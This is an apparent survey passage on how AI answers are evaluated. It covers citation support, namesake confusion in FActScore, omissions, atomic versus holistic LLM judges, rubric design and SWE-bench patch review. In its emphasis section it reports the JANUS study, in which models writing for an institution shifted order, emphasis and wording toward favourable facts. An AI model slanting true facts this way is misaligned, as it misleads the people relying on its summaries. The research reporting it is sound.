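Xu et al. and Qian et al. both sampled equal numbers of claims for each label, so we can roughly compare their agreement rates of 98% and 46%. Part of the gap probably comes from differences between the models. GANDR's auditor is a small open model, although the larger models in Verma's test also did poorly with legal citations.

The subject matter probably makes a bigger difference. More than half of the search summaries were about sports or entertainment, and their claims resemble those in biographies. Whether a page gives the start time of a broadcast, for example, is a yes-or-no question. Legal support often depends on analogy, and two passages about the same doctrine can support different conclusions. Some legal claims are about what a document leaves out. In one of GANDR's examples, an answer claims that a contract does not address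 the ownership of intellectual property and cites a clause about revenue sharing. The tool rightly labels the claim unsupported, but no single clause could support it, so a checker would have to read the whole contract.

Xu and colleagues also gave their verifier more text. A typical summary cites eight pages, and a claim counts as supported if any of them supports it, even one that isn't linked beside the claim. Verma's models checked whether one particular page was enough to support a claim. A reader who clicks only the link nearest each claim in an AI Overview would probably find support for fewer than 89% of the claims.

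### Medical citations

Medical results also depend on what a checker counts as support. SourceCheckup, an automatic audit by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2025), tests whether the web pages a chatbot cites support its medical answers. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the audit as finding that half or more of the responses weren't fully supported. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that a working link did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even from systems that retrieve their sources.

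A failure rate of half or more sounds much worse than 11% of claims, but a response fails if even one of its claims does. By the same standard, 58% of the AI Overviews fail, since only 42% had support for every claim. (Xu and colleagues describe SourceCheckup's result as 50% to 90% of statements, which would be a much worse result than the same share of responses.)

Zhang and colleagues tested a stricter kind of citation, in which a model attaches a word-for-word quotation to each claim so that a clinician doesn't have to open the source. Fourteen models answered 222 questions using four US guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A program checked that each quotation appeared in the guideline, and a language model judged whether the quotations alone supported the claim. The judge agreed well with two human annotators from the research team (kappas of 0.86 and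 0.81).

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims that the quotations fully support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Most of the shortfall comes from details the quotation doesn't cover. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised telling a pregnant patient about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week. The quotation gave the dose and purpose but not the week. Less often, a claim made a recommendation stronger than it was in the source or extended it to more patients.

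The missing detail was usually somewhere in the guideline. When Zhang and colleagues let the judge search all the sections the model had read, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The lower figure matters to a doctor who reads only the quotation, and the higher one to a developer who wants to know how often the model goes beyond its sources. The difference suggests that checking claims against whole pages, as Xu and colleagues did, can raise a score substantially.

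### When the source is the problem

A claim can pass all these checks for support and still be wrong because its source is wrong or out of date. For example, the hospital website treated dizziness on standing up as the same as orthostatic hypotension. Of the four guidelines that Zhang and colleagues used, one dates from 2019 and the others from 2025 and 2026, so a model could quote the oldest one exactly and still give outdated advice.

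Lawyers can look up whether a higher court has overruled a case, but people without a lawyer often lack access to commercial legal databases, as Liu and colleagues point out. Verma's test does not check whether a case is still good law or binds the court in question.

Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited websites was largely independent of the share of supported claims, so an evaluator has to check both.

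An answer can also look better supported if it leaves out sources that disagree. One AI Overview described *Good Grief* as Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a film director. Xu and colleagues' verifier labelled the claim "ambiguous" because one cited page dated the film to 2024 and another to 2023. If the summary had cited only the first page, the label would have been "clear". To detect such an omission, a checker has to search beyond the cited pages, which risks retrieval errors.

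## True claims that add up to a misleading answer

An answer can mislead even when every claim in it is well supported, because a reader takes in the claims together while a verifier checks them one at a time. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography written by Llama 2, in which Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but for different men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and a man from American football who died in 1970. Every fact in the biography matched one man's page or the other, so its FActScore was 100%.

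### One page for each person

Chiang and Lee's remedy, D-FActScore, sorts the facts into groups before checking them. Two facts belong to the same group if a reader with no other knowledge might think they are about the same person. The evaluator then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the group's facts against that page alone:

D-FActScore = facts supported by their own group's page / all facts

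Suppose a biography has ten facts, six from the swimmer's page and four from the other man's. Its FActScore is 100% and its D-FActScore is 60%. If the text had made clear that it was about two men, the facts would form two groups and both scores would be 100%.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia. They gave each model five retrieved passages per name and asked for a biography. Annotators checked 100 biographies from each of three models.

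| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | D-FActScore from the automatic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 88.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 86.4% |

Llama scored above Tulu on FActScore because it copied sentences from the passages, but below it on D-FActScore because it was worse at distinguishing people with the same name. The automatic version of D-FActScore ranks the models correctly but shows only about half of Llama's drop from its FActScore. These are old models, and newer ones probably confuse namesakes less often, but the flaw in FActScore doesn't depend on the model.

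D-FActScore checks only one kind of connection between facts, whether they concern the same person. Chiang and Lee also mention false causal links, a problem they leave unsolved. For example, someone could write that Tokyo has about 14 million people because no mountain in Japan is higher than Mount Fuji. Both facts are true, but the second does not explain the first.

### Four ways to mislead with true claims

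Imagine a blood pressure drug called Arvexin. It works, but it can cause fainting, it is dangerous for people who take potassium tablets, and its only trial excluded everyone over 75. Here are four misleading answers about it:

| Fault | Answer | Why it misleads | Can a better splitter help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False link | "Doctors began prescribing Arvexin in 2019, so stroke deaths fell in 2020." | Both things happened, but the fall had another cause | Yes, by extracting the causal link as a claim |
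| Omitted warning | "Take one Arvexin tablet each morning with water." | It doesn't mention potassium tablets | No, because there is no text to extract |
| False emphasis | Five sentences on the benefits, then "some patients have fainted" | The risk looks trivial | No, because a list of claims doesn't show how much space each one had |
| Conclusion that doesn't follow | "Arvexin worked well in its trial, and your mother, who is 82, has high blood pressure, so it would suit her." | The trial tested nobody her age | Partly, by extracting the conclusion, but the verifier still has to judge the reasoning |

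False links can also involve order or contrast. "He took Arvexin and fainted" and "he fainted and took Arvexin" contain the same two claims but imply different orders of events. "Unlike older drugs, Arvexin needs no blood tests" will pass if the splitter keeps only the part about Arvexin, even when the older drugs need no tests either.

A splitter may also discard the conclusion. VeriScore skips advice, so "it would suit her" might never reach a verifier. Unsupported conclusions are a known problem in medical writing, where researchers call them spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) uses abstracts from 30 cancer trials. The trials found no statistically significant effect on any primary outcome, but the abstracts overstated the treatment's benefit. A verifier could confirm every number in such an abstract and miss the exaggeration.

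### Restoring links and conditions

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, measured how much of this kind of meaning a splitter loses. They took answers to 14 real user prompts, split them with SAFE's method, and had four annotators review the 451 extracted facts. About 13% of the facts were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. For example, one answer included the prediction that gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extracted fact left out the condition. The extracted facts also entirely missed an average of 1.24 links of time, cause or condition per answer.

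The VeriFact tool repairs SAFE's list of extracted facts before verification. A program finds words in the answer that appear in none of the facts. Three language models then look for incomplete facts and missing links, and a problem counts if any of the three reports it. Finally, a model rewrites the incomplete facts and adds a new one for each missing link.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested VeriFact on answers that SAFE had handled especially badly. The share of incomplete facts was 56.7% with SAFE, 41.7% with the next best method and 22.5% with VeriFact. Missing links fell from 1.22 to 0.76 per answer. GPT-4o did the grading and was also one of the three models VeriFact uses to look for problems, so the test probably favours VeriFact.

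When people completed the incomplete facts by hand, the verifier gave 24.9% of them a different label. The number of supported facts fell sharply and the number of contradicted ones rose, so the incomplete facts had made the answers look more accurate than they were. However, VeriFact doesn't look for lost contrasts. Its verifier also has to judge each restored link from search snippets, which may confirm that two events happened without showing that one caused the other.

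Like other added context, a restored condition that is wrong can make an otherwise correct claim fail. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) avoids this by storing a core fact and its qualifiers separately. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" becomes a core fact about the population and two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. The verifier checks all three together but marks which part is wrong. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 2/3, whereas VeriScore would give it 0.

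On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. TriQua also had the smallest error with each of the four other models tested as splitter and verifier. The gain is real but small, and partial credit suits misleading answers poorly. "Arvexin is safe for people who take potassium tablets" could earn half credit for the core fact that Arvexin is safe, although the qualifier makes the sentence dangerous.

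Checking a claim whole sometimes works better than splitting it. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger gave verifiers short claims along with the evidence. With their largest Qwen model, checking each claim whole gave an F1 of 86.2, slightly above the 85.9 for TriQua, which splits claims into parts. The gap was wider with a smaller Qwen model (87.6 against 83.5). TriQua was too strict because it rejected a claim if any part was rejected.

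*ElementCheck* checks some sentences whole and others in parts. It draws a graph of the people, things and dates in each sentence, with a line between any two that the sentence connects. If the graph is in one piece and no two items are more than three steps apart, the verifier checks the sentence whole. Otherwise it checks each connection separately, with the full sentence as context, and the program rewrites any undecided parts as new claims and searches again.

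On 2,468 sentences that all three tools covered, ElementCheck reached a balanced accuracy of 57.1% across three labels (supported, refuted and not enough evidence), compared with 51.8% for VeriScore and 48.0% for FaStFact. With the last two labels merged, ElementCheck and VeriScore were about equal, so ElementCheck's advantage over VeriScore seems to come from distinguishing false claims from those without enough evidence. The graph contributes little to accuracy; using it to choose which sentences to check in parts beat choosing the same share at random by less than one percentage point. Keeping the whole sentence preserves links within it, but *ElementCheck* reports that the method only partly handles evidence spread over several paragraphs and broader causal reasoning.

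### Emphasis and its effect on readers

Splitting an answer into claims more carefully doesn't help with misleading emphasis. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested whether a writer's goal changes how language models present a fixed set of facts. Each of its 160 scenarios describes someone facing a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, and lists six true facts, three in favour and three against. A model summarizes the facts twice, first neutrally and then on behalf of an institution that wants, for example, more customers.

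One of their measures is emphasis. If T⁺ is the amount of text about favourable facts and T⁻ the amount about unfavourable ones, then

emphasis = (T⁺ − T⁻) / (T⁺ + T⁻)

A summary with 120 words on benefits and 40 on risks scores (120 − 40)/160, or 0.5, and an even split scores 0. The researchers subtract the neutral summary's score to isolate the effect of the goal. To measure order, they pair each favourable fact with each unfavourable one and calculate how much more often the favourable fact comes first.

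Across 12 model set-ups, the goal hardly changed which facts the models included. The largest shift towards favourable facts amounted to about one fact in every eleven summaries. Order and wording changed more. With DeepSeek v4 in its reasoning mode, the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by 17 percentage points. GPT-5.4 showed a smaller shift in order (6 points) and almost none in emphasis, but its wording became more favourable. An example of such wording is "just $8,900" for a maximum cost of $8,900. A claim-by-claim check would pass nearly all of these summaries, and so would a check for missing facts.

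JANUS measures texts rather than their effects on readers, but experiments suggest that true claims can mislead people. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which false statements were no more persuasive than true ones with selective framing. In another experiment, people read accurate GPT-4o summaries of historical events with a liberal or conservative slant. The slant could influence their political views, according to PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*. Writers can also mislead readers unintentionally. UC San Diego's *Missing Information Can Misinform* describes research by the economist Marta Serra-Garcia in which attempts to make science more engaging helped some readers learn more but left many with an incomplete understanding,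 even when the text contained no errors.

### Writing the omission as a claim

A defender of claim-by-claim checking can reply that omissions and links are claims too. A verifier can read the answer and check whether "the answer warns people who take potassium tablets" is true, and can do the same for "the answer gives the risks as much space as the benefits". On this view, the checks above fail only because their lists of claims are too short.

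The reply works best when a source shows what the answer should contain. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tests AI judges on clinical notes, where the source is the transcript of the consultation. When the judges scored a complete note and the same note with one fact removed, they gave the incomplete one the lower score only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did better when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. It still missed most of the omissions, even though every missing fact was in the transcript.

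A doctor's advice has no transcript to compare it with, so someone has to write the list. For NOHARM, Wu and colleagues needed 12,747 specialist ratings to cover 100 cases, or about 127 per case. That much work is practical for a test that many developers will reuse, but not for each new question a patient asks.

A model could write the list instead. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 540 answers in MedExpert. Clinicians had found 34% of them incomplete in ways that could cause harm. Three models each wrote a checklist for every question and graded the answers against it. They scored a random complete answer above a random incomplete one 50% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-5 Mini's checklists caught every incomplete answer, but only because they failed nearly all the complete ones too.

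DeLucia and colleagues also tested models with checklists that clinicians had written for HealthBench, and the same measure rose to between 85% and 93%. But the reference labels came from another model that had applied the same checklists, so the higher score mainly shows that models agree on how to apply a checklist they are given.

DeLucia and colleagues also compared the reasons given when a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete. Across all their methods, the two identified the same gap only 24.6% of the time and entirely different gaps 30.2% of the time. In one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician's concern was a missing warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen. The model's critique was that the answer lacked advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia. A developer who revised the answer using the model's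 verdict would not have addressed the clinician's concern.

Specialists don't always agree on which omissions matter. *OmitEHR* (2026) presents a tool that searches for omissions in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed 250 of the omissions it suggested. Of these, 141 were clinically meaningful according to at least one clinician, but only 71 according to both.

Using an expert's answer as the list has a similar weakness. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), four models answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer. Each left out 64 to 68 pieces of information that the experts had included, but added 51 to 62 correct ones that the experts had left out. A check against the experts' answers would count the models' omissions but give no credit for their correct additions.

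Combining several answers gives a fuller list of reference facts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues built the FactRBench test alongside VeriFact, with 1,096 questions and reference facts for each. For 649 questions, the facts come from four language models' answers and were checked for accuracy. For the other 447, they come from popular Reddit answers. The test can identify answers that are accurate but unhelpful. When asked why English was not the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1 70B confirmed that it wasn't but gave no reason. Its answer had 100% precision and 34% coverage.

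GPT-4o covered 77% of the reference facts on the first group of questions, where its own answers had supplied some of them, and only 17% on the Reddit questions. The Reddit figure is low partly because people's answers vary so much, and a good answer doesn't need everything that several people thought to mention. FactRBench gives every reference fact the same weight, so leaving out the potassium warning would lower the score no more than leaving out a piece of trivia, and wouldn't lower it at all if none of the reference answers mentioned potassium.

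Sometimes only the writer knows what a text leaves out. For *AuditFraudBench* (2026), annotators judged whether passages from company reports would mislead investors. A company might, for example, credit its growth to customer demand and leave out that it had recorded sales too early. The annotators could recognize such omissions because they had evidence from later enforcement cases, which investors did not have at the time.

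## Experiments comparing judgment of the parts with judgment of the whole

A list of an answer's claims can't include what the answer leaves out. To measure how much this matters, a researcher can have one judge grade the same answers twice, changing only whether the judge splits them into claims. Zhang (2026) ran this comparison in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, using AI judges and a reference answer for every question.

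### Four ways to judge one answer

The judges labelled each answer supported, partially supported or unsupported. An accurate answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. One question was when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference gives two dates, 28 July 1923 for the bridge and 26 October 1928 for its arch, but the tested answer gives only the first. The table shows how a judge checks this answer under each of the four prompts, and the verdicts Claude Opus 4.6 gave.

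| Design | What the judge lists | What it finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | One claim, that construction started on 28 July 1923 | The reference supports it | Supported |
| Judge the whole | No claims; it weighs correctness, completeness and unsupported detail together | The arch date is missing | Partially supported |
| Split the reference | Two claims, one for each date | The answer covers only the first | Partially supported |
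| Split both | One claim from the answer and two from the reference | The answer's claim holds, but the arch date is missing | Not reported |

The first verdict is wrong under the labelling rule, because the arch date isn't on the judge's list.

Zhang used 200 questions from each of three test sets. ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several readings, and QAMPARI has questions with a list of correct answers. For each question in these two sets, one test answer copied the reference and the other contained about half of the expected content. In TruthfulQA, the second answer was wrong, typically a common misconception. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

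| Design | ASQA accuracy | QAMPARI accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy | Tokens per ASQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 56.5% | 92.8% | 97.8% | 475 |
| Judge the whole | 72.0% | 99.8% | 96.8% | 410 |
| Split the reference | 93.3% | 99.5% | 97.3% | 526 |
| Split both | 80.3% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 701 |

On ASQA, labelling everything "supported" would score 50%, so GPT-4.1 gained little from splitting the answer. It recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers that way, compared with 87% when it split the reference. Across the three judges that tried all four designs, splitting the reference beat judging the whole by 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points on ASQA. It also used 28% to 29% more tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, which largely determine its cost. On QAMPARI there was almost no room for improvement, and splitting the reference used 63% to 69% more tokens.

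Splitting the answer into claims did better on TruthfulQA. It was at least as accurate as judging the whole answer for all four judges tested, and about three points more accurate for two of them. A misconception is something the answer states, so it appears in the list of claims. For example, one answer said that you have to drive on the right, while the reference said that it depends on the country. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the answer unsupported when it split the answer into claims, but partially supported when it judged the answer as a whole.

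The prompt for judging the whole answer mentions completeness and the main prompt for splitting it doesn't, which could explain part of the gap on ASQA. Zhang tested this with another splitting prompt that asked for completeness. On 50 ASQA answers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% with either splitting prompt and 88% to 94% with three versions of the whole-answer prompt.

The results for splitting both sides are harder to interpret, because this design also lists the missing content but was less accurate on ASQA than splitting the reference alone. One possible reason is that all the prompts ask for the verdict before the lists. About three-quarters of the outputs contained only the requested fields, so in those cases the judge had probably given its verdict before writing any claims. A program that used both completed lists and labelled an answer incomplete whenever something was missing might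 do much better.

### When the reference asks for too much

Someone who asks when construction of the bridge started may not care about the arch. Even the judge that marked the answer down for leaving out the date called it "supplementary information".

Zhang relabelled 60 of the test answers by hand, using a standard closer to factual correctness. The new labels differed on nine, all of them ASQA answers that had counted as incomplete. One answered the question by giving the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment, but left out the date Congress passed it. The ranking of the designs reversed for all three judges. With the new labels, GPT-4.1's correct verdicts rose from 49 to 54 when it split the answer, rose from 50 to 53 when it judged the whole, and fell from 56 to 51 when it split the reference.

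The reversal is based on nine answers and one person's labels, and that person may have seen the judges' verdicts. But the mechanism is clear. A judge that looks for everything in the reference will penalize an answer for omitting things nobody asked for.

A second check used answers written by two Claude models. Judges that split the reference called most of the full answers incomplete. Nobody had checked the full answers, so some may really have been incomplete. The shortened versions were unreliable too, since 25 of the 100 were the full answer with an extra full stop. For all three judges, judging the whole answer still matched the intended labels more often than splitting the answer did.

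### Asking sub-questions together or one at a time

An evaluator can also split the grading standard by asking a judge several narrow questions about an answer instead of one broad one. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, using InfoBench, a test of how well AI systems follow instructions. For 50 instructions with five responses each, three experts had given every response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it met each part of the instruction.

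Two AI judges then did the same tasks. The table shows how closely they agreed with the experts, measured by Kendall's tau, which compares how two graders order each pair of items. Tau is 1 if the graders always agree and 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Sub-questions, all in one request | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Sub-questions, one request each | 0.464 | 0.445 |

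Most of the damage therefore came from asking all the sub-questions together, which made the judges lean heavily towards "yes". A good first impression may have carried over from one question to the next, which psychologists call a halo effect. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its AI judges consider one criterion at a time by default.

The remaining gap may not mean that the split judgments were worse. The first row compares two sets of overall scores, but the other two rows compare sets of yes-or-no answers, which produce many ties and so limit how high tau can go. If experts answered "yes" 80% of the time, a judge that rated every "yes" item above every "no" item would reach a tau of only about 0.57.

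Results for school essays were mixed. On one argumentative task, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.437 on the overall score and 0.362 to 0.497 on separate criteria such as organization and word choice. On two tasks based on a source text, agreement on the overall score was 0.695 and 0.629, and agreement on every separate criterion was lower. Adding three example essays and more context raised agreement on all the separate criteria, in some cases above agreement on the overall score. Huynh and colleagues suggest that scoring criteria separately helped more on the argumentative task because graders using its overall rubric had to weigh many things at once. The human overall scores and the human scores on separate criteria came from different datasets with somewhat different criteria, so the comparison is loose.

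### Combining the sub-scores

Even perfect answers to the sub-questions don't determine an overall score. In InfoBench, the same experts scored each response overall and answered the sub-questions about it, but their overall scores and their shares of "yes" answers agreed with a tau of only 0.534. The share of "yes" answers gives a minor formatting request as much weight as the main task.

The usual remedy is to give each criterion points and calculate

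score = points for the criteria that the answer meets / total positive points

*ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that this approach treats criteria as independent and their effects as additive. The approach can't express a rule such as "a dangerous dose outweighs everything else" unless someone adds it separately.

When Huynh and colleagues compared split scores with overall scores for the essays, they used a stricter rule called Pareto dominance. Under this rule, one essay beats another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If essay A scores 5, 5 and 2 on three criteria and essay B scores 3, 3 and 3, A has the higher average, 4 to 3, but neither essay dominates because B is better on the third criterion. The rule avoids arbitrary weights, but a single disputed sub-score can leave no winner where there was a clear preference.

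Counting how many criteria an answer meets has a different drawback. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), it produces many ties because it ignores how well or badly the answer met each criterion.

On average, though, the rule for combining judgments may matter less than the choice of criteria. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and judgments the same and found no consistent gains from special weights or a hierarchy of criteria. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) asked an AI judge to pick the better of two sets of search results in 2,000 pairs that people had already compared. The judge agreed with people on 68.7% of pairs without a rubric and 79.3% with one. Removing the fine sub-criteria from the rubric lowered agreement by 5.0 points and removing the criteria for faults lowered it by 6.5, but removing the weights lowered it by only 0.3. The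 rubric also specified what to look for, so the gain of 10.6 points isn't due only to splitting the judgment into parts.

### Yes-or-no criteria for health advice

The largest reported gain comes from a Google-led project on personal health assistants, which answer questions using data such as a user's sleep and blood tests. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built RubricsTree, a tree of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. A lead physician and eight health researchers and engineers developed it from about 4,000 real questions. For each new question, a language model selects the relevant branches, and an AI judge checks the answer against each selected criterion separately.

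Agreement with human experts rose from 0.291 to 0.876 on the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), and from 0.431 to 0.787 on Cohen's kappa. The ICC is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than between graders. The human panel was one physician and five other health experts, so this is only partly agreement with clinicians.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the baseline was another evaluation system built on broad principles. RubricsTree also had different criteria, more specific medical content and a step that removed irrelevant questions. Kappa measures agreement on individual criteria, so experts and AI judges may agree that an answer mentions a patient's blood sugar without agreeing on whether the answer is good advice.

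In another test, which didn't depend on the experts, Zhang, Li and colleagues replaced users' health data with plausible but wrong values and checked whether the resulting answers scored lower. RubricsTree scored them lower in at least 97% of cases in every category, compared with 49% to 58% for the baseline. This suggests that the specific criteria detect bad answers that the broad ones miss, though it doesn't show whether a well-written prompt for judging the whole could do the same.

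The rule for combining the criteria is a weak point. Each branch of the tree divides its weight equally among its sub-branches. If one of two main branches has 2 criteria and the other has 10, each criterion on the first counts for 1/4 and each on the second for 1/20. A criterion's weight therefore depends on how many others the panel placed beside it, so one about tone can count for more than one about an emergency referral. NOHARM's severity weights are better suited to medical advice.

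### Which criteria graders agree on

Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) found in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* that the wording of a criterion can determine whether splitting a judgment into parts helps. Four physics instructors and GPT-4o graded handwritten solutions to an exam problem about a thrown stone. The first rubric had six skills, each with one score for the entire solution. The second also covered six skills but awarded points for visible steps in each part of the problem.

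With the first rubric, the instructors agreed well on whether a student had recognized the type of motion (an ICC of 0.93) and converted vectors correctly (0.89), but much less on whether the student had clearly identified the physical principles (0.44). The second rubric replaced that last criterion with specific checks, such as whether the student had set vertical acceleration equal to gravity, and agreement rose to 0.94. Agreement on carrying out the algebra and calculations remained the lowest of the six, at 0.60, and fell to between 0.43 and 0.46 when GPT-4o joined the graders without seeing an example. Even on an arithmetic criterion, graders may disagree about how to treat an error that affects later steps.

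The instructors' agreement on total scores (ICC) rose from 0.88 to 0.94 overall, and from 0.28 to 0.89 for middling solutions. These gains are weaker evidence than they seem, because each rubric was used on a different set of ten solutions. The figure of 0.28 comes from three solutions, and ICC tends to be low when solutions are similar in quality. The instructors' scores for the same solution also varied less in the second round, with the average standard deviation falling from 1.7 points out of 18 to 1.0 out of 20, but three of the second ten solutions were perfect, compared with one of the first ten.

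The AI grader had other problems even with a checklist. When Tang and colleagues showed GPT-4o one example of a perfect solution, its marks for some imperfect solutions changed greatly. The instructors gave one student 18 out of 20 on average. GPT-4o gave the same student about 20 without the example and 9 to 13 with it.

### How much the official answer does

A rubric often contains both a list of criteria and a model answer, so a benefit that seems to come from splitting may come from the answer. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, separated the two. Six AI judges, made up of two models at three levels of reasoning effort, graded answers to 12 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. They graded the same answers under three conditions:

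| What the judge received | Agreement between judges (ICC) |
|---|---|
| Criteria and the official answer | 0.880 |
| Only the official answer | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference. When Lin also removed the official answer, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks and the judges had more trouble telling good answers from bad. This problem was smallest on a mathematics question and a civics question that the judges could work out for themselves. On questions that they could check only against the official answer, the score differences between answers shrank to about a third of their original size.

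No person graded these answers, so the figures show whether the judges agreed, not whether they were right. The two can come apart. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified the wording of a rubric for judging summaries and raised agreement among AI judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, without bringing them closer to human ratings. (Simply presenting the rubric as a list of sub-criteria slightly lowered agreement among the judges.)

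Lin's result seems to conflict with the ASQA test, where every judge had the reference and splitting it still helped a great deal. The kind of reference probably explains part of the difference. An exam board writes its official answer to show what earns marks, while an ASQA reference is a passage covering several readings of a question. A judge can easily overlook one of those readings. Lin's judges were also newer models. The ASQA test scored judges against labels that depend on completeness, while Lin measured only agreement among the six judges, which would stay high if they all missed the same omission.

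Three of Lin's 12 questions were writing tasks without an official answer. With or without criteria, the judges gave all six writers' essays nearly the same mark. Perhaps the essays were equally good, or perhaps the judges couldn't tell them apart.

### When each approach works better

Splitting the reference is better when a good answer must cover several things and someone reliable has listed them. The list should contain only what the question requires, and the judge should consider each item separately. A treatment plan is one example, if specialists have already decided which actions matter. Splitting the answer is better suited to finding false statements and showing a reviewer where they are. An evaluator who cares about both coverage and accuracy needs two lists and an explicit rule for combining them, since asking one model to do everything in a single request worked less well on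 ASQA.

Judging the answer as a whole is a good choice when the reference contains more than the question asks for, or when a short official answer already makes the standard clear. It also costs less, so it makes sense to try a careful whole-answer prompt before anything more elaborate. This advice is partly extrapolation for long specialist answers, because Zhang's controlled comparison used general-knowledge questions, and the health and physics studies changed more than whether the judgment was split into parts.

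Some verdicts depend on a trade-off that judging each part separately doesn't settle. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared two responses. All agreed that the first was more cautious and the second more direct, but two preferred the first overall and five preferred the second. More precise sub-questions wouldn't have resolved the disagreement, because they already agreed on the parts. Software maintainers make a similar judgment when they decide whether to accept a patch that passes its tests.

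## Software patches that pass tests and are rejected by maintainers

A maintainer is a programmer who decides which changes go into a software project. In many public projects, anyone can propose a change, called a patch or pull request, and AI systems now propose many. The maintainer reads the patch and merges it into the project, asks for revisions or rejects it. Reading patches takes time, so developers of AI systems mostly grade them by running tests.

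### One bug and four checks

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a small bug in range(), a function in the programming language PHP that lists the values between two endpoints. The call range(9.9, []), whose second endpoint is an empty list, crashed PHP because the function wrongly treated the endpoints as text.

Two patches stop the crash. PHP's developers corrected the rule that recognizes text. The other patch keeps the faulty rule and reports an error whenever either endpoint turns out not to be text. A test suite replaces the question "is this a good fix?" with narrower questions that a program can answer:

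| Check | Question | Developers' patch | Other patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Does the program still compile? | Pass | Pass |
| Crash test | Does range(9.9, []) run without crashing? | Pass | Pass |
| Older tests | Does everything they cover still work? | Pass | Pass |
| New test | Does range(9.9, '0') give the right list? | Pass | Fail |

PHP lets programmers combine a number with a digit in quotation marks, and the second patch breaks this. Without the last test, the two patches would look equally good. Le and colleagues collected 112 bugs with such tests and found that newer models had improved at stopping crashes, but only slightly at passing the developers' own tests.

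Even the last test covers only one input, whereas a mathematical proof can cover all of them. None of the four checks assesses whether the patch is readable or fits the rest of the code.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI coding ability, grades patches by running tests. It has 500 real problems from 12 Python projects, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The AI system receives a user's description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test, including those that failed on the old code and those that already passed. A system's score is the share of problems it solves.

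The test suite is the verifier here, and because of the all-or-nothing rule, one badly written test is enough to cause a false rejection.

### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a comparison of these tests with maintainers' judgment. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the SWE-bench Verified problems. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. METR's counts imply that 265 of the patches had passed the tests.

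The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR didn't tell them who had written each one. For each patch, they accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, because METR had restored old versions of the code. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI systems.

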